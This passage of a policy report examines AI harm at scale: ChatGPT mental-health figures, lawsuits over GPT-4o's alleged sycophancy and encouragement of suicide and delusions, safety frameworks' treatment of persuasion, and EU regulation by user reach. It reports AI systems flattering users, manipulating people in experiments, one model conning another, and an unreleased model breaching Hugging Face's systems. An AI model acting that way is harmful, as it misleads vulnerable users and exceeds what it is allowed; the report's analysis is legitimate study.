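The rows overlap because one person may show more than one sign. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares were unchanged, 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods and users changed.

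Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 556 people in a million are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 500 people correctly and 1,000 incorrectly, so the flagged group is 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of it are false alarms. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI says that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

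Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused these crises. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night or because they are ashamed to tell a friend. The chatbot might then help them, make things worse or have no effect. Finding out which would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use it.

The figures are better evidence of how much depends on ChatGPT's replies. If it gave harmful replies to one in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people, it would affect 1,200 people a week.

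OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92% in test conversations involving severe mental health symptoms, from 77% to 91% in those involving self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% in those involving emotional reliance. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately picked conversations that its models handled badly. The responses are also hard to judge, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the results suggest that one update can improve the answers vulnerable users get as quickly as another can make them worse.

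### Why long conversations are riskier

Many of the most serious allegations involve conversations that continued for weeks or months. Longer conversations are riskier partly because the model has more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who receives 1,000 replies has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

In practice, each of a model's replies depends on what came earlier in the conversation. If the model has agreed that a neighbour is spying on a user, that agreement becomes part of the input for its next reply. The user may return with more supposed evidence, and the model may agree again. A single-question test would miss this. OpenAI now also tests long conversations, and estimated in 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in difficult ones.

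### Where the lawsuits stand

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, brought in August 2025 after he died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but didn't, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In November 2025, lawyers brought seven more cases involving six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025), an allegation about the model in general, not just the April update.

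A California court began coordinating the cases in February 2026, when there were twelve (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Publicity brings in families whose losses happened earlier, so the increase doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

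One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and didn't end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If this is true, the improvements OpenAI had announced six months earlier didn't prevent a serious failure.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that it was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability doesn't apply. The families argue that the company designed ChatGPT to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that this is a defect.

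The families must also connect the conversations to the deaths. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. The connection may be easier to show when someone follows specific medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

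Other suits concern violence against third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed one of the resulting cases to proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss claims over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

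Some of the alleged failures were decisions by people rather than by the chatbot. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, claim that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team's recommendation to report the attacker's account to the authorities, but OpenAI disputes this.

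State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage suicide, and also complain about children's data and agents that act without permission. A claim about misleading the public may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because it depends largely on what OpenAI knew and what it told people.

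## How do AI developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion and manipulation?

Google DeepMind has what it calls an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation, its name for AI-driven changes in belief or behaviour that could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk from December 2023 until April 2025, then left it to usage rules and monitoring. In May 2026 it listed manipulation again in a separate document, but set no level that would trigger action. Both companies' frameworks deal mainly with deliberate misuse, so they hardly cover a popular assistant that misleads its users by mistake.

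### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for deciding when its most capable models need extra protection. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could contribute to severe harm. For each one, it defines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need, called a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It then runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a new model is to each CCL. An alert threshold slightly below each CCL gives the company time to prepare, since a model might otherwise reach the CCL between two rounds of tests.

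Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) needs both security and deployment measures. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Deployment measures, such as safety training, monitoring and account bans, make misuse harder. Staff then estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the model is released to the public. If a model reaches no CCL, Google DeepMind considers it acceptable to release as far as these risks are concerned.

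OpenAI's framework uses two capability levels. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical capability also needs them during development. These requirements can slow development. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also added monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. The current framework would not require similar measures for any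 result on a persuasion test.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

In its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It included persuasion because very persuasive content normally takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce unlimited amounts of content, up to its own level of persuasiveness, at almost no cost.

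| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief that "goes against their natural interest" |

OpenAI compared a model rated Medium for persuasion to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, and thought a model rated High could dramatically affect elections. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or below after safeguards, so one that still scored High for persuasion could not have been launched.

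OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applied the scale to text and voice separately, and reported that the model's text "marginally crossed into medium risk" while its voice was Low. The model's articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of 12 comparisons. Spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and almost none of that effect remained a week later.

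OpenAI also scored GPT-4.5 as Medium, this time using tests in which the model tried to persuade another AI. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In the other, it had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing the word, and it succeeded 72% of the time. These tests are quick to repeat, but they measure how easily one model fools another, which may be a poor guide to how people respond. OpenAI acknowledged that real-world risk also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, and said it was reconsidering its approach.

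The scale also had a wide gap between Medium and High. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, an AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, so it would clearly exceed the "random person" in the definition of Medium. But it's unclear whether a champion debater is comparable to a country-wide change agent, or how a researcher would measure one. If OpenAI had kept the scale, it would now have to make a difficult decision about whether its models were Medium or High, and their release would depend on the answer.

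### Why OpenAI removed it

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet them but didn't assess it against each one, so the last column of the table gives this report's judgement, based on research on persuasion.

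| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the definition of severe harm | Disputable |
| Net new | An outcome that 2021 tools couldn't achieve at the same scale or cost | Disputable |
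| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to repair | In some cases |

Persuasion is easier to measure than most dangerous capabilities because researchers can safely test it on thousands of people. But the results don't closely predict harm. Eight weeks of covert arguments from an ordinary assistant changed people's opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

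Severity is the biggest obstacle, partly because of how OpenAI defines it. A manipulated election might do enormous damage without killing anyone or producing a bill that economists could agree on. Yet even the count of deaths and injuries isn't out of reach for a product as popular as ChatGPT. With 1.2 billion weekly users, 3,000 grave injuries would require harm to one user in

1,200,000,000 ÷ 3,000 = 400,000

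This shows only that a very low rate of harm would be enough. The known evidence falls far short of that rate. There are 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, which the courts haven't decided.

Persuasion arguably meets OpenAI's novelty criterion, under which a change in scale or cost counts as new. Nobody in 2021 could hold millions of private conversations at once and argue better than a champion debater in each. However, propaganda and scams are much older than 2021, and adverts may still be a cheaper way to win votes.

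The last criterion excludes most persuasion, because opinions drift back and people can hear the other side, but it doesn't exclude all of it. Depositors can empty a bank within a day, and a country can't easily rerun an election when voters later change their minds. The framework requires only one plausible scenario of severe harm, so persuasion could still qualify even though most of it is mild and temporary.

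OpenAI also created "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promised to study these and develop better tests. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list, but not persuasion.

That omission drew criticism. OpenAI had argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond too, but denied that this relieves the company of responsibility, and pointed to the old definition of Critical. The piece also quoted an assessment by OpenAI's own o3 model, which recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, was more neutral, telling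 Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach".

### What usage rules cover

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion in three other ways. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and investigators look for influence operations among its customers.

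These measures may well stop more propaganda than a capability test would. But usage rules apply to customers and, unlike a capability threshold, don't limit what the company itself may release. If OpenAI's next model were twice as persuasive as the last one, these rules would not require the company to delay the launch.

They also do little about harm that no customer intended. Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Keeping persuasion on the list probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the old tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, and the update did much of its harm by agreeing with them.

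### Manipulation returns, without levels

OpenAI later published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

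The other three risks each have a table of three tiers with examples, but manipulation has only a paragraph, which describes the approach as exploratory. OpenAI doesn't yet estimate the probability or severity of this harm, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

There is a good case for monitoring because laboratory tests can greatly overstate what happens in everyday use, and an influence operation becomes visible only when someone runs one. But monitoring finds a problem after it has reached people. It is also a weak commitment if the company doesn't say what it would look for and which finding would make it withdraw a model. The document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't define what level of risk would be unacceptable for manipulation.

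OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the Astra and Hugging Face cases, that it is revising the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern cybersecurity, monitoring and alignment, and it didn't mention persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the one in force.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind warns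 that it may change the level substantially and that research on harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover CBRN weapons and the risk of a model undermining human control, but not manipulation or cyberattacks. A model that could cause such harm through manipulation would therefore need no extra safeguards under this framework, although Google's other safety policies would still apply. Google DeepMind may add more levels later.

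The framework recommends a security level for each CCL, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself, factors that "count against" security measures that would seriously hold back innovation. Even so, it recommends the same level for manipulation, 2+, as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Only the thresholds for automating AI research have higher levels. The argument concerns the theft of model weights, not the safeguards on a public product.

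When Google DeepMind staff estimate a model's remaining risk, they can take into account that a small private release may be much safer than a large public one. This is one of the few places where any developer's framework accounts for reach, but staff make the estimate only for models that have already reached a threshold. A model just below the manipulation CCL could go to billions of people without that estimate. The framework also defines misuse as the work of "threat actors". A wide release gives more of them access, but the definition doesn't naturally cover a company that steers its own assistant, or honest mistakes that many users believe.

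Staff may also consider whether rival models with weaker safeguards are already available. If they are, releasing one more model may add little danger. This reasoning applies well to weapons, because someone who wants instructions for making a poison can use the least protected model. It applies less well to influence, because a default assistant reaches many more people than an equally persuasive model on an obscure website.

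### How often a model manipulates, and how well

In March 2026 the company published experiments that form the basis of its tests for this threshold. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health.

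Participants first stated their views. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- material that involved no AI
- a model that they steered towards an outcome without explicitly telling it to manipulate
- a model that they explicitly told to manipulate

Afterwards, participants stated their views again and made a choice with something at stake, such as simulated investments in the finance studies. The researchers then told them what the experiment had been about.

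The studies measured efficacy, which is how far the model changes what people believe or do, separately from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. The researchers measured propensity by counting these tactics in the transcripts. The models used them most when told to. They were least effective on health, where the studies tested whether they could change people's preferences for dietary supplements. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a single score for persuasion could hide a serious weakness in one area.

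An example with invented numbers shows why both measures matter. Suppose one model manipulates in 100 of every 1,000 conversations and changes the person's decision in 5% of them, while another manipulates in only one of every 1,000 but succeeds 30% of the time:

- Frequent but weak: 100 × 0.05 = 5 changed decisions
- Rare but strong: 1 × 0.30 = 0.3 changed decisions

The weaker manipulator does nearly 17 times as much damage in ordinary use. If a criminal takes control of each model and makes it manipulate every time, the stronger one does more damage, changing 300 decisions compared with the weaker one's 50. Efficacy is therefore the better measure for deliberate misuse, which is what the CCL covers. For a public assistant that nobody has told to manipulate, propensity matters just as much.

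King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities, from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence. This distinction is sensible for many purposes, but it leaves out the common problem of persuasion through false claims. In other experiments, the most persuasive chatbots won people over with large numbers of factual claims, many of them false. Counting manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, could miss such conversations, but measuring changes in belief would catch them. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

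Propensity can change quickly between versions of a model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade users when asked to. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful subjects. In FAR.AI's tests of newer models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's had improved, while Google's had become worse. Setting a threshold for severe capability evidently doesn't ensure that models below it behave well.

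### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, the other big developers had no threshold for it either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's draft framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not match their current policies. Outside its framework, Anthropic has election rules for its users and has published how often requests break them.

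### Does slow harm deserve weaker controls?

Google DeepMind's argument about speed and OpenAI's criterion of "instantaneous or irremediable" harm rest on the reasonable idea that when harm builds gradually, people have time to notice it, warn each other and fix it. There is some evidence for this. A few sentences of warning cut a chatbot's persuasive effect almost in half, and an operator that finds a shared error can correct it for everyone who asks later.

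But slow harm is often harder to notice. The total depends on how many people a fault affects each day and how many days pass before someone fixes it. Suppose an obvious fault misleads 10,000 people a day and the company fixes it in three days, while a subtle one misleads 100 people a day for two years:

- Obvious fault: 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 people
- Subtle fault: 100 × 730 = 73,000 people

The numbers are invented, but the known failures fit the pattern. Users spotted Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours, while Google's misleading liver test ranges had been appearing for an unknown length of time. Social defences are also weaker when answers appear in private conversations.

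Some informational harm happens quickly. A bank run can take less than a day, and a false answer that spreads on the morning of a vote leaves almost no time to correct it.

The argument from speed therefore works for Google DeepMind's main use of it, deciding how much to spend on protecting model weights from theft, because someone who wants a persuasive model has easier ways to get one than breaking into Google. The argument is much less convincing as a reason for lighter controls on a public assistant. Slow harm from an assistant calls for different controls, such as regular audits of its answers and a published level of error that would force a correction, and these may take as much work as tests before release.

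### Is capability the right trigger?

A capability threshold makes sense for biological weapons because one person with the right help could cause a disaster, so the main question is whether the model can provide that help. The number of users matters less, though more users means more people who might try. The effect of persuasion, however, also depends on the size of the audience, which a capability test doesn't measure.

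A small open model tuned for persuasion can be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so capability is also a poor way to identify dangerous systems. A framework that covers only the most advanced models won't apply to the small one or stop anyone from building it.

Tuning can also make the big companies' own models more persuasive. In the largest persuasion experiment, the newer post-training of GPT-4o increased persuasion more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power did. A company that tracked only model size and general test scores could miss most of that increase.

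The frameworks treat tuned versions of models unevenly. In 2023, OpenAI planned to tune versions of each model for the misuse in question and test them. Under its 2025 framework, if a model was below High, a tuned version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of tuned models, and wrote on X that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Google DeepMind checks new versions after each round of post-training, including some less advanced models. But those checks rely partly on a model's size and its results on general benchmarks, which might barely change when a model becomes more persuasive.

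Capability still has one great advantage as a trigger, because a company can measure it before anyone outside uses the model. Measuring it also helps show the worst that someone could do with the model if they found an audience. A company can't be sure how many people will use a new product, but it knows the audience is large when it puts a new model into an assistant that already has a billion users. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a model's deployment conditions change significantly. Its examples are letting customers tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major features, but not a large increase in users.

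## Which laws regulate AI systems by their reach or influence?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the clearest example of a law that regulates by reach. It puts stricter duties on search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT must meet those duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act also covers influence, but its rules mostly depend on a system's methods, its intended purpose or the computing power behind it. California's law on advanced AI covers only disasters with certain listed causes, which excludes most informational harm.

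### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026. It did so because ChatGPT had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the figures for the three search engines in the category.

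| Search engine | Declared monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million |
| Microsoft Bing | 119 million |

ChatGPT's audience has since grown. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months ending 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

The threshold is based on the link between reach and impact. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes the designated services as those with the widest reach "and therefore the most potential for impact".

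It was less obvious that a chatbot is a search engine. Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that a written answer is another format. It also cites a passage in the preamble to the AI Act, according to which a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single output could count as a search engine. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

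Some lawyers had doubts. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) reports that Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, said only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Barata also distinguished a tool that helps people search from one that delivers an elaborate answer.

The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that platform law usually protects companies from liability for content their users upload. Putting a chatbot in that category would have implied that its answers are someone else's content, which is hard to defend when the company's own model writes them.

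### Which duties apply now, and which start in January

ChatGPT already had to meet the DSA's general rules for search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that both the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to these rules since 2024. For example, OpenAI publishes its EU user numbers and provides a form for reporting illegal content.

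The stricter duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. OpenAI will then have to:

- assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year
- take steps to reduce the risks it finds
- pay for an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to internal data
- publish a searchable record of its adverts
- offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user
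- report on its content moderation twice a year

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the rules.

Systemic risks under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The DSA sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. A company must look for risks from "the design or functioning" of its service as well as from the way people use it. The DSA therefore covers an honest mistake about two medicines, even if nobody misused the service, and an operator's decision to slant the answers, both of which most company frameworks leave out.

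A company must also assess the risks before it launches any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. This is a legal deployment threshold, but it's unclear how it applies to a chatbot. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that AI products change much faster than older online services and that companies have little guidance. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed the model without adding a function. If a change like that doesn't count, OpenAI might not have to examine it until the next yearly assessment.

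The most useful of the new duties may be giving researchers access to data, since outsiders otherwise can't see the operator's logs. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks or check whether the company's safeguards work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, suggested that the right might extend to training data or even model weights, where researchers need them to identify a risk. She told Jahangir that the AI Act gives researchers no such right.

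In practice, access has been slow. Germany's regulator received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. Researchers without approval can use only what is public on the service's interface, which excludes most ChatGPT conversations because they are private.

The audits have an obvious weakness too, since the company chooses its own auditor.

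Other duties are hard to apply to a chatbot because lawmakers wrote them for feeds and lists. A user who wants answers without profiling can turn off ChatGPT's memory, but Olaizola Rosenblat observes that the chatbot still draws on what the person revealed earlier in the conversation, such as an illness or their politics. The record of adverts raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing adverts beneath ChatGPT's answers in Europe a week before the designation, and it lets advertisers suggest which kinds of conversation suit their products. Publishing those suggestions would show whether a company had asked for its adverts to appear when people describe their symptoms, though Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist publishing them.

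### What a user count leaves out

The DSA's threshold doesn't depend on a model's tools, permissions or capability. ChatGPT would still count as a very large search engine if OpenAI removed every tool except web search. An agent that moves money for five million Europeans would fall below the threshold. An access-based tier would catch that agent but could miss a read-only system with many users.

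A user count is only the first factor in the model of expected harm. The yearly assessment is supposed to cover the others by finding out what people see, how it affects them and how much damage follows. A company's reach therefore determines whether it must investigate, and it uses the findings to identify what needs fixing. This is sensible because a company can count its users much more easily than it can measure changes in their behaviour.

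But the companies count their own users, and the Commission publishes the figures with a note that it hasn't necessarily accepted their methods. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Lorente and Gardhouse argued for counting all ChatGPT users, since ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and cited an estimate that it searches for at least 46% of prompts.

The counting method doesn't affect ChatGPT's status, because its search users alone far exceed the threshold, but it could decide the status of a smaller rival. Suppose a chatbot has 80 million monthly users in the EU, and 40 million of them ask something that triggers a web search in a given month. The chatbot is below the threshold if only those 40 million count and well above it if all 80 million do.

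The same uncertainty affects which answers the duties cover. Stan, citing Politico, gives the example of asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, which should fall under the DSA. A conversation about whom to vote for may not, although it is more likely to influence the vote.

Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic, noting that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and that companies must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission can investigate related systems too. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, OpenAI has some room to define its own obligations. A wrong answer to someone asking about two medicines is equally dangerous whether the model found it on a web page or produced it from its training, and the user may not notice which happened.

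Small services with vulnerable users are another gap. Suppose a health chatbot has two million users, one in 100 of them gets bad advice about a medicine, and 20% of those change what they take because of it:

2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 4,000 risky doses

That is twice the figure in the earlier invented example, where an answer engine had 100 million users and only one in 10,000 saw the bad advice. Yet this chatbot would have less than a twentieth of the users required for designation.

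The DSA also counts each service's users separately. If 50 apps with five million users each rely on the same model, one fault in the model could reach 250 million people even though no single app meets the DSA's user threshold.

It also matters whether an assistant is part of a larger product. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in April 2023. Google's separate Gemini app was not among the three designated search engines on 31 August. Grok is part of X, a designated social network. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it too had been part of a designated social network. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026.

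### Slow enforcement

The stricter duties will start about 15 months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million EU search users in October 2025. Penalties take longer. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products.

This pace is too slow to stop a failure like Grok's in July 2025, which lasted 16 hours. It is better suited to faults that persist for years, such as a slight bias in an assistant's answers, if the company's assessment or an outside researcher finds them.

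Compliance is also expensive. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, supports the designation but cites estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform. Rules this costly can protect established companies from competition. A high threshold reduces that danger because new companies don't have to comply until they are large, but it also lets small services escape the rules.

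### What the AI Act counts as dangerous influence

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has several separate triggers.

| Provision | What brings a system or model under it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm | February 2025 |
| Annex III | Being intended to influence votes | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII | A model's computing power, capabilities or reach | August 2025 |

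Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to services of any size, so they could protect users of a small companion app that the DSA doesn't reach.

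However, the conditions exclude most of the problems that answer engines cause. A mistake isn't a manipulative technique, even if a million people believe it. Deliberate steering may also fail to meet the conditions. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored e-books changed what people chose, but choosing a different book is hardly significant harm. The same tactics would come much closer to meeting the conditions if they led people to take out a ruinous loan.

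The high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include those "intended to be used" to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties by 16 months.

The word "intended" limits which systems qualify. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters would qualify, while tools that only help a campaign with its logistics are exempt. A general assistant that millions of people consult before voting probably wouldn't qualify, because its developer intends it for many uses, such as recipes and homework. If an operator secretly told that assistant to campaign in a referendum, its purpose would change, but a regulator would have to find the instruction before acting on it.

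The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to combining capability with reach. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria concern size and capability, but they include the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

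This second route matters because persuasive models can be small. Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that researchers tuned for persuasion, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the automatic threshold. The Commission could consider designating such a model if it had a large audience, but it would have to justify the designation, whereas designation under the DSA depends mostly on the number of users.

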